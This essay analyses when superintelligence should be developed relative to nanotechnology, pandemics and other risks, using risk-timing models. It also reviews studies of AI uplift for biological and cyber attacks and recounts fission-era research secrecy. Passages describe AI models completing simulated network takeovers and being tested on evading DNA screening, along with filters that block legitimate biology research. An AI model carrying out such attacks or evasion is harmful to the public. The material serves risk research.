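Let A be superintelligence, with a step risk of 10 percent, and B nanotechnology, with a step risk of 5 percent. Suppose Bostrom was right in 2002 that superintelligence would protect against nanotechnology much more than the reverse, so that *mA* is 0.8 and *mB* is 0.1. All four numbers are invented. With superintelligence first, the chance of survival is 0.90 × 0.99, for a total risk of 10.9 percent. With nanotechnology first, it is 0.95 × 0.91, for a total risk of 13.6 percent. In this example the more dangerous technology should come first, as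 long as *mA* is above about 0.21. But Nielsen fears that *mA* could be negative, and a value of −0.5 would raise the total risk with superintelligence first to about 16.8 percent.

The calculation so far treats superintelligence as equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If people can put it first only by hurrying it, its step risk rises, and putting it first is no longer safer once that risk passes about 12.7 percent. Even with a mitigation of 0.8, that allows an increase of only 2.7 percentage points, because nanotechnology's whole risk is 5 percent and protection against it can't remove more than that.

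The tolerable increase in danger is even smaller if superintelligence might have come first anyway, because hurrying it adds danger in every case but improves the order only if nanotechnology would otherwise have come first. If the chance of that is one in four, the tolerable increase falls to a quarter of 2.7 points, or about 0.7.

State risk, which accumulates over time, instead favors developing superintelligence first. Suppose nanotechnology carries a risk of 0.1 percent a year for 20 years, until superintelligence ends that risk. The total risk with nanotechnology first then rises to 15.3 percent, and it would be worth hurrying superintelligence if its step risk were below about 14.4 percent.

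### When to stop waiting

The rule treats each step risk as fixed, but people may learn to handle a technology while they wait for it. Binder (2021) built a minimal model of this trade-off for superintelligence. According to the summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), the best time to launch is when the relative improvement in safety equals the background risk.

To derive the condition, let *s* be the yearly background risk, meaning the chance that some other catastrophe strikes first. Let *p* be the step risk if people launch superintelligence at time *t*. The chance of surviving until then is e^(−*st*), so the chance of a good outcome is

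e^(−*st*) × (1 − *p*).

Another year of waiting shrinks the first factor by roughly the fraction *s*. If safety research works, it also enlarges the second factor. Waiting pays as long as the gain is the larger fraction. Suppose a year's research would raise the chance of a successful launch from 90 to 91 percent, a relative gain of 1.1 percent. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, people should wait. They should launch when the two fractions are equal:

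(yearly fall in *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *s*.

If *p* falls at a constant relative rate *k*, its yearly fall is *k* × *p*, and the condition becomes *p* = *s*/(*s* + *k*). If the step risk falls by 10 percent a year (*k* = 0.1) and the background risk is 0.1 percent (*s* = 0.001), this is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. The best time to launch is when the step risk has fallen to that level.

The starting risk determines how long the wait is but does not change the threshold. If the risk starts at 10 percent, the wait is about 23 years and the total risk, including the background risk during those years, is about 3.3 percent. If it starts at 50 percent, the wait is about 39 years and the total risk is about 4.8 percent.

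Both rates are guesses, and the threshold is sensitive to them. If safety improves by only 1 percent a year, the acceptable risk rises to 9 percent, because waiting gains little. If safety does not improve at all, people should launch at once, however dangerous the launch, since a constant background risk eventually kills everyone. This last result holds only if nothing except superintelligence can ever reduce the background risk. If better vaccines or fewer nuclear weapons could reduce it, the case for launching regardless of the danger would disappear.

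The same formula can include a second technology. If nanotechnology has a 2 percent chance of arriving in any given year and a step risk of 5 percent, it adds 0.1 percentage points a year to the background risk. Slowing nanotechnology therefore lowers the risk that people should accept from superintelligence and lets them wait longer for it.

The formula also shows how one country's interest can differ from everyone's. A government that fears destruction in a war may estimate its own background risk at 1 percent a year. With safety improving by 10 percent a year, it would accept a step risk of 9 percent. If researchers then publish a technique that cuts the step risk from 20 to 5 percent, that government has a reason to launch immediately. Humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the step risk fell to 1 percent, so the improvement in safety could increase the total danger.

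### Estimates of the risks

The numbers come from surveys and individual judgement because nobody can estimate these risks by counting past cases. GiveWell's *Differential technological development*, a 2015 post on the early thinking of the Open Philanthropy Project, used a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI.

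The other 14 points, spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, come to about 0.16 points a year. If AI that arrives safely ends all the other risks, getting it a year sooner removes about 0.16 points of risk. A relative rise of 3.3 percent in the AI risk, from 5 percent to about 5.16 percent, would cancel that benefit. Getting AI ten years sooner removes about 1.65 points, and the AI risk would have to rise by a relative 33 percent to cancel that.

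Whether AI risk would rise that much depends on how useful the lost years of research would have been. In GiveWell's example, 20 more years of research would halve the AI risk, from 5 to 2.5 percent. Each lost year therefore adds 0.125 percentage points to the AI risk, slightly less than the 0.16-point reduction in risk from having AI a year sooner, so faster AI is safer on balance.

More recent estimates reverse this result. McAleese combines three of Ord's 2020 figures (1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers) to get a risk of about 8 percent from technologies other than AI. Adding 0.3 percent for a century of state risks such as nuclear war brings the total to about 8.3 percent, or 0.083 percentage points a year, which is half the yearly figure from 2008.

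Estimates for AI vary much more. Ord put the risk at 10 percent over the century. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. It also cites estimates of 25 percent from Samotsvety Forecasting, for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, for AI development at full speed. Repeating GiveWell's calculation with these figures gives the following thresholds.

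| Estimated risk from AI | Where it comes from | Relative rise in AI risk that cancels a one-year speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Lower median in surveys of AI researchers | 1.7 percent |
| 10 percent | Ord; upper median in surveys of AI researchers | 0.8 percent |
| 25 percent | Samotsvety Forecasting | 0.3 percent |
| 75 percent | AI Futures Project | 0.1 percent |

The lowest estimate for AI is the same as in 2008, but the conclusion changes. If 20 years of research would still halve a risk of 5 percent, losing a year of it raises the risk by 0.125 percentage points, while the gain is now only 0.083 points. At 10 percent, the loss is three times the gain. GiveWell's method also counts the protection from other risks in full, even though people get it only if AI goes well. Correcting for this hardly matters at 5 percent, but at 75 percent it leaves only a quarter of the gain.

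The figures in the table are only roughly comparable, because some are for extinction, some for takeover and some for existential catastrophe. The AI figures already include assumptions about when AI will arrive and how much preparation will come first. Ord's 10 percent, for instance, assumes that people make a serious effort to reduce the risk. Subtracting the benefit of more preparation from such a figure could therefore count the same research twice.

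The calculation also spreads the other risks evenly over the century, and evidence suggests that forecasters do not expect this. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) reports forecasts from a tournament of subject experts and superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term questions. They estimated the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years.

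| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 percent | 1.5 percent | 4 percent |
| Subject experts | 1.22 percent | 8 percent | 10.25 percent |

Subtracting each date's figure from the next one's gives a rough yearly risk. The experts' forecasts imply about 0.34 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and 0.045 points a year after that. By their figures, getting safe superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2041 would give about seven times as much protection from such pandemics as getting it in 2070 instead of 2071. The superforecasters expected a nearly constant yearly risk of 0.05 or 0.06 points. The two groups disagree much more about extinction, which is also far less likely than a pandemic that kills 1 percent of people. Clancy estimates that the experts' figures imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'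 figures do.

Clancy uses these forecasts to ask whether science as a whole should go faster, since faster science brings both new medicines and new weapons sooner. If there is no danger to civilisation, the benefits outweigh the harms as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15 percent a year to mortality, and the forecasts are well below that. With the experts' extinction risk, however, in one version of the model, accelerating science is a mistake for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that. The two groups' forecasts can therefore support opposite policies, even though the groups had discussed the same questions with each other.

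### Testing McAleese's numbers

McAleese tried to estimate how much each year of preparation is worth. He supposed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, choosing that figure because it lies between 10 and 90 percent. He also guessed that safety research would reduce the risk by about one percentage point a year, which means solving the problem would take about 50 years.

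The case for delay is overwhelming if only state risks are weighed against it, since a gain of 1 percentage point is about 300 times his yearly state risk of 0.003 percent. McAleese was less sure of the case once he counted the risks from other new technologies. Those total 8 percent, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI, so he thought that accelerating AI might reduce the overall risk if the other dangers proved somewhat larger or were growing.

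The best timing depends on how much each risk changes when AI arrives a year later, not on the two totals. Spread evenly over a century, the 8 percent risk from other technologies comes to 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of the 1 point that McAleese expects a year of safety research to remove. On his numbers, delay is clearly better. The two yearly amounts would be equal only if nearly all of the century's risk from other technologies fell within the next eight years.

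This conclusion rests on guesses, but McAleese considers an estimate within a factor of ten good enough because existential risks differ from one another by several orders of magnitude. That precision is enough for comparisons with asteroids or nuclear war, but not with the other technologies, because if safety research gains only 0.1 points a year instead of 1, the two sides are almost equal.

His suggestion that low state risk would permit a delay of 1,000 years also goes further than his model supports. If research solves the problem in 50 years, the remaining 950 years add state risk without improving safety. Assuming that AI risk falls steadily may also be too optimistic, since researchers probably solve the easier problems first. If AI risk instead starts at 50 percent and falls by 2 percent of its current value each year, it still drops by 1 percentage point in the first year. With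 a background risk of 0.083 percent a year, Binder's formula then gives a wait of about 126 years and a launch at a step risk of 4 percent. This calculation favors very long delays, but it assumes that somebody can enforce them.

Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that attempts to separate secret science from open science succeed for "perhaps half a decade". Clancy replies that a delay of several years could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. If safety improvements cut the step risk by 10 percent a year, a five-year delay would reduce it from 10 percent to about 6 percent. The delay would also add about 0.4 percentage points of background risk, at 0.083 points a year.

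### Counting only people now alive

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom accepts much higher risks than these calculations would justify. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and for them the main danger of waiting is death from ordinary causes.

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

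(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Any risk below about 97 percent satisfies this condition. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, which is a guess about future medicine. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

Bostrom next allows safety to improve over time. Binder's condition helps explain why the acceptable risk stays high. A remaining life of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, 25 times the background risk in the earlier example. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, this higher death rate raises the acceptable step risk from about 1 percent to about 19 percent, so someone who starts at a risk of 50 percent should wait about nine years. If safety improves ten times as fast, three years are enough. If it improves by only 2 percent a year, launching immediately is best, because people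 would die faster than the technology became safer. Bostrom also finds that waits are longest at rates of progress between these extremes, and that most are shorter than ten years.

Bostrom also varies the values in the model. Giving less weight to years in the distant future generally lengthens the best wait, since a very long life is then worth less, but it can shorten the wait if life after superintelligence would also be much better than life now. He then allows for people who would refuse a fair bet between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. This makes the best waits somewhat longer, but the degree of caution he takes from health economics is mild. In the simple choice between 40 and 1,400 years, it lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97 to about 93 percent.

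If a treatment for ageing arrived before superintelligence, people could wait for safer AI without losing so many lives. In Bostrom's example, a treatment expected within five years would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent. A 50-year delay would then do existing people no more harm than a delay of less than ten years does at present death rates. This gives even someone who cares only about people now alive a reason to put life extension first. However, Bostrom treats this case as a variation and does not estimate how likely such a treatment is without superintelligence. If near-superintelligent systems spread new bioweapons, the best wait would instead be shorter.

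The paper also explains Bostrom's advice to move quickly and then pause briefly once a capable system exists. He expects safety research to go unusually fast at the start of that pause, partly because the system itself can help. Very rapid progress might last for weeks or months, and fairly rapid progress for about another year, before the easier problems run out. In some of his scenarios, speeding up the work before the pause is worthwhile because this productive period then starts sooner. The lengths of these periods are assumptions that have not been tested by observation.

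The mathematician Olle Häggström is dismayed by the whole exercise. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the model leaves out future generations, although many people now alive care about them. Bostrom thinks that people's concern for their children and their concern for their parents roughly cancel out, but concern for people not yet born has nothing to cancel it. Häggström also doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks that anyone who launches superintelligence should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom's paper does not discuss.

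Bostrom says that he has left the interests of future people for later work, and that his results do not by themselves imply a policy. Haggstrom finds this disclaimer too convenient, because policymakers may take the conclusions and forget the restriction. He is right that the conclusions depend mostly on the restriction. A person who counts only present lives may accept a 19 percent risk when a person who counts all future lives would wait until the risk fell to 1 percent, even if they agree on every fact about AI. The objection about consent is separate and does not depend on the numbers.

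### When nobody knows how well safety research works

All these models depend on how fast safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing that rate. The regulator wants to keep the chance of catastrophe in any month below a ceiling, and to limit any delay to 12 months so that a rival does not take the lead. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed would take 18 months, so the delayed version may take at most 30. Without further research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve its danger nearly six times. At the assumed rate, this takes 17.2 months with all of a laboratory's computing power devoted to safety. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both limits. A workable plan,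 in which the laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety and then resumes development, requires research to be at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan's results also bear on Bostrom's advice to pause late. In the basic scenario an early pause is better, because what researchers learn protects every later system and waiting is less dangerous while systems are weak. A year's pause at the start, with research effort moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. A later pause is better only under particular conditions. If the productivity of safety research triples as systems improve, and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best pause starts in the tenth month, but it lowers the final risk only to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Gan takes the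 main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements and says that they are not estimates. The rate of safety progress, for example, comes from a judgement that a regime of outside risk assessment would lower the danger from 75 to 40 percent.

If the rate of progress is unknown, a regulator may do better to adjust the pace as evidence comes in than to choose a date beforehand. Similarly, when Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best plan is to launch early if a system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator overseeing a firm that may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm to others. People learn about the technology both by expanding its use, which they cannot undo, and by waiting, which delays its benefits. The regulator best protects against the worst case by capping how far the firm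 may expand in each period and revising the cap as it learns. Among the policies that give this protection, this is the only one the regulator would never later have a reason to replace. The result still holds when delay gives people time to develop safeguards. The paper does not calculate how tight the cap should be for any actual technology, since that would require the same unknown rate of progress.

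## Measurements of what AI does to biological and cyber risk

Bostrom expected superintelligence to protect people from other dangerous technologies, while Nielsen fears that it could help attackers more than defenders. Nobody can test either view directly yet. But weaker AI is already widely used, and researchers have begun to measure how much it helps both people who might start an epidemic or break into computers and those who try to stop them.

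These measurements are weak evidence about superintelligence, because a chatbot's effect on beginners in a laboratory does not show whether a far more capable system with a long lead over its rivals could prevent an attack. They are better evidence about the years before superintelligence, when AI might increase a danger that a later system would remove.

Most studies also test only attackers or only defenders. AI's net effect depends on how much it helps attackers compared with defenders, so an experiment on would-be attackers alone cannot show whether AI raises or lowers the risk.

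### Beginners in a laboratory

In the first experiments, people wrote plans for biological attacks. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes one from 2023 in which three small groups of students without scientific training used language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, then ran a larger test with 45 participants, giving some the internet and a language model and the others only the internet. The plans written with a model did not score significantly higher.

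A biological attack requires laboratory work as well as a good plan. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do such work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

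For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day trying to teach themselves five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a common laboratory tool rather than a dangerous pathogen. Staff gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. The assessors did not know which participants had used a model.

The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

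With so few successes, though, the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they found, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some results suggested that the models helped with parts of the work. About 69 percent of the people with models managed to grow the cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models also had the higher completion rate on 21 of the work's 22 steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95 percent interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling.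 They added this analysis because completion rates were so low, and it deserves less weight than one planned from the start.

The participants' accounts help explain why the effect was small. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, and a beginner may not notice the errors. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

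The trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory, combine the separate tasks into one project or turn a virus into a weapon. But a determined attacker could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks and use a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Language models helped beginners far more when the work was done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with models also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often scored higher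 alone than when beginners used them, so many participants were not getting the best results from them.

Both studies used models from about the same period, so newer AI cannot explain the contrast. A more likely explanation is that these systems can answer questions about laboratory work much more easily than they can help an inexperienced person complete it. The comparison is rough, because one study measured accuracy and the other completed tasks, but it is still a reason not to treat a test score as a measure of danger.

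### What developers conclude about their own models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checks its most capable models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher threshold if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

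In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It called its judgement about the higher threshold "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 could probably help an expert team develop a new weapon faster and with a materially better chance of success. Anthropic reached the same conclusions about both thresholds for Claude Opus 5 in July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 repeated them in September.

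The finding on the lower threshold can be reconciled with the laboratory trial, in which beginners with AI did no better overall. Anthropic says that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has reached this threshold, and that it errs on the side of caution, so treating a model as dangerous is partly a decision to put safeguards around it. The trial estimated the average effect on a group of beginners, which can be small even if AI helps a few capable people a lot.

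The trial also used models from mid-2025, about a year older than Mythos 5, and judged people by what they produced in a laboratory, whereas Anthropic relied mostly on expert opinion, written plans and automated tests. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, biology experts worked through attack scenarios with an early version and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged about 0.22.

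Some of Anthropic's findings agree with the trial's. Mythos 5.1 made errors of scale and presented guesses as established figures. Users who knew how to challenge its advice usually caught these mistakes, while others carried them forward. This suggests that present systems may help experts more than beginners. A state weapons programme already has skilled staff, and a model that saves them time could be more dangerous there than in a student's hands.

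Few people outside Anthropic have seen the full evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of the higher threshold. But it notes that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and it objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of this risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

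According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven companies to have reported a controlled trial with human participants by the middle of 2025. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models would be a better check on the company's judgement than another written exercise.

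### Screening orders for DNA

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether DNA companies' screening of orders would still catch dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. The researchers submitted more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins to four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands went undetected.

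The researchers then worked with the providers to update the software. In a second trial, the updated systems caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reported. These were computer predictions, and it is unclear how the proteins would behave in reality. The 97 percent is a share of sequences, not the share of attacks that screening would prevent.

AI weakened a safeguard in this case, and defenders recovered most of what they had lost. This is encouraging, but it does not show that AI made anyone safer than before. The defenders also found the weakness themselves before any known attacker used it, and they could fix it by changing the software of a few providers. They cannot count on either advantage. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed to the harder future problem of recognising a dangerous artificial protein that nobody has listed yet.

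Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran an automated test of the model's ability to evade the same screening. The model met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that such scores predict whether a design would work biologically, and it plans to stop using the test.

### Gains for defenders against disease

Measured gains in vaccines, diagnostic tests and disease surveillance are harder to find. The clearest results are in planning and analysis, which come before all three.

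For the June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5, six biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to produce a complete strategy for protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered fungus. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. With eight-hour days, that would make the teams about 36 times as fast. Two of the three teams led by general microbiologists outscored all three teams that had specialists in plant disease.

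No team worked without AI, so the time saved depends on the graders' guess. The teams also did not grow a protected plant. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

The June exercise is also hard to classify as good or bad news. Anthropic described it as defensive, yet considered it the strongest sign that Mythos 5 might be near the higher weapons threshold. If AI can supply missing expertise to a team protecting a crop, it may also help a team planning to destroy one.

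*EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a group of AI agents that builds and analyses models of how an epidemic spreads through a network of contacts. The agents complete a full cycle in less than half an hour, while a human expert would need at least 38.4 hours. Faster modelling could, for example, help a health ministry choose between school closures and vaccination. But the system has not yet used real-world data or forecast an actual outbreak.

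These results therefore give little support so far to the argument that AI will protect people against engineered pandemics. They show that AI can speed up some of the thinking that defence requires, but whether patients get a vaccine sooner depends on how much of the delay is caused by the time that thinking takes.

Safeguards against misuse can also hold back defensive work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. Honest research can look like preparation for an attack, so a filter that stops attackers will often stop researchers too. Anthropic was also setting up a programme to give vetted researchers fuller access. If such a programme works well, defenders could have better AI than most attackers. If vetting is slow, or attackers steal the model, defenders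 could lose that advantage or attackers could gain one.

### Forecasts of epidemic risk

None of these experiments measures the chance of an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, then revised their estimates under various assumptions about AI.

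| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 percent |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 percent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 percent |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4 percent |

On these figures, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk that would follow if AI let half of non-experts make influenza. The safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* include protection against users who try to bypass a model's restrictions, a legal duty on DNA companies to screen customers and orders, and a requirement that the most advanced models remain proprietary. That last requirement would not be met if one capable developer let anyone download its model.

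All these measures limit access to dangerous help. They don't include better vaccines or earlier detection, so the fall to 0.4 percent is not evidence that AI itself protects anyone. In the terms used for step risks, AI has a mitigation of about −3.2 without the safeguards and about −0.3 with them. These figures come from opinions about an annual risk from present-day kinds of AI, and an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far from an existential catastrophe. They should not be used in a calculation about superintelligence as if they were measurements of its effect.

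One of the survey's assumptions had already come true. The institute and the research group SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it matched the top virologists, a result most survey participants had not expected before 2030. Read literally, the survey implies that the risk had already risen to 1.5 percent a year.

The forecasters in the earlier survey may have attached too much importance to a written test. In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial and to estimate the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3 percent, although o3 had passed the virology test months earlier. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because the respondents were different and the later question also covered outbreaks that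 cause $1 trillion in damage.

The later group also expected too much from AI. Its median forecast was that 12 percent of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27 percent with them. Virologists overestimated the beginners most. After seeing the results, 26 respondents lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2 percent.

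The median respondent expected that if the trial were repeated with the models of 2026, 7 percent of the people with AI would succeed, rising to 11 percent in 2030. If 25 percent succeeded with AI and only 5 percent without it, respondents' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 percent. This fivefold increase in beginners' success would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker faces many other obstacles.

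A model in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a steeper increase. If AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped significantly with carrying out an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, which corresponds to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures, which are highly uncertain, imply that an average epidemic of this kind would kill around two million people.

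The laboratory trial does not rule out an increase of 10 percentage points. At the upper end of its 95 percent interval for the core tasks, the success rate with AI is 2.62 times as high, which would raise a rate of 6.6 percent to about 17 percent. The trial is a reason to lower the more alarming estimates, but it is too small to justify dismissing them.

### Attack and defence in computer security

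AI's ability to attack computers has grown quickly in tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives AI systems security tasks and measures the length of each task by the time human experts need to complete it, either timed or estimated. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of task that the best systems can complete 80 percent of the time doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer systems, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than expected from either trend.

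The exact rate is uncertain because only six of the problems take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the limit of its ability. AISI also limits how much text a system may process on each problem, which makes results comparable over time but understates what the newest systems can do.

AISI also runs longer exercises in which an AI system has to take over a simulated company network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first system to complete a 32-step attack of this kind. A later version completed it in six of ten attempts, and succeeded in three of ten on a second network that no system had beaten before. In both exercises, the attacker started with access to the network and nobody was defending it.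 A real company may notice the intrusion and shut the attacker out, so AISI plans to add active defences.

There is much less evidence about defenders. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models, but it gives no figure for how fast they repair them. Anthropic sells a service that searches a customer's software for weaknesses and suggests fixes for a person to review. Its September 2026 release also lets every user look for flaws in source code, though its filters still block many requests that could help an attacker. These products show that defenders have the tools, but they don't show how many flaws defenders fix before attackers exploit them.

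Finding a flaw helps both sides, but an attacker then has to turn it into a working attack, while a defender has to correct the program, check that the correction breaks nothing else, and get it installed on every affected machine, often by other organisations. As an invented example, suppose the defenders' work takes 30 days and attackers need 60 days to find and use the same flaw, so the defenders finish first. If AI cuts the repair time to 20 days and the attackers' time to 10, the attackers finish first, even though both sides have become faster. Measuring both times for the same flaws would test AI's effect more directly than simulated attacks do.

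Public institutions may also be slow to build national defences. The British intelligence agency GCHQ is developing an AI-powered national system to defend against hacking, which may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. AISI's measure of attack ability would double about 13 times in those five years if it kept growing at its February 2026 rate, though the institute does not present its curve as a forecast.

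Over a longer period, defenders of software have an advantage that doctors lack, because developers can use AI to find and fix a program's flaws before releasing it. Nobody can remove the human body's weaknesses in the same way before a new virus appears. AI could therefore make computers safer while making epidemics more likely, and a single value for how much AI mitigates risk would hide the difference. Even in software, the improvement would come slowly, because hospitals, factories and governments keep using old programs for years.

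## Limits that scientists set on their own research

A safeguard can arrive before a dangerous technology only if someone delays the technology while others build the safeguard. Scientists have tried several times to delay their own research in this way, mostly without being legally required to. In the best-known case, biologists agreed to postpone certain experiments until someone had built a bacterium too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Other groups paused their work, or asked colleagues to keep quiet, without deciding what would have to change before they could resume.

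### Nuclear fission

The physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear weapons in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium atoms can split. He had realised that if a particle striking an atom made it release two more, those could strike other atoms, and the energy would grow explosively. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another (Weart 1976, *Scientists with a secret*). Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and they found secrecy alien to science.

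In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons can split uranium. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough new neutrons. Only two groups were doing the experiments to find out, Frédéric Joliot's in Paris and one at Columbia University in New York that included Szilard and Enrico Fermi. Yet both groups believed that laboratories everywhere were racing them. When Szilard proposed secrecy, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

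Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February 1939. In his recollections, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, he says he suggested that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if a chain reaction looked possible. Weart reads the letter as more tentative, mainly telling Joliot that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own work on fission but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

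By then German troops had marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that they would do no harm. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future results, and Niels Bohr agreed to the plan although he doubted that secrecy would work.

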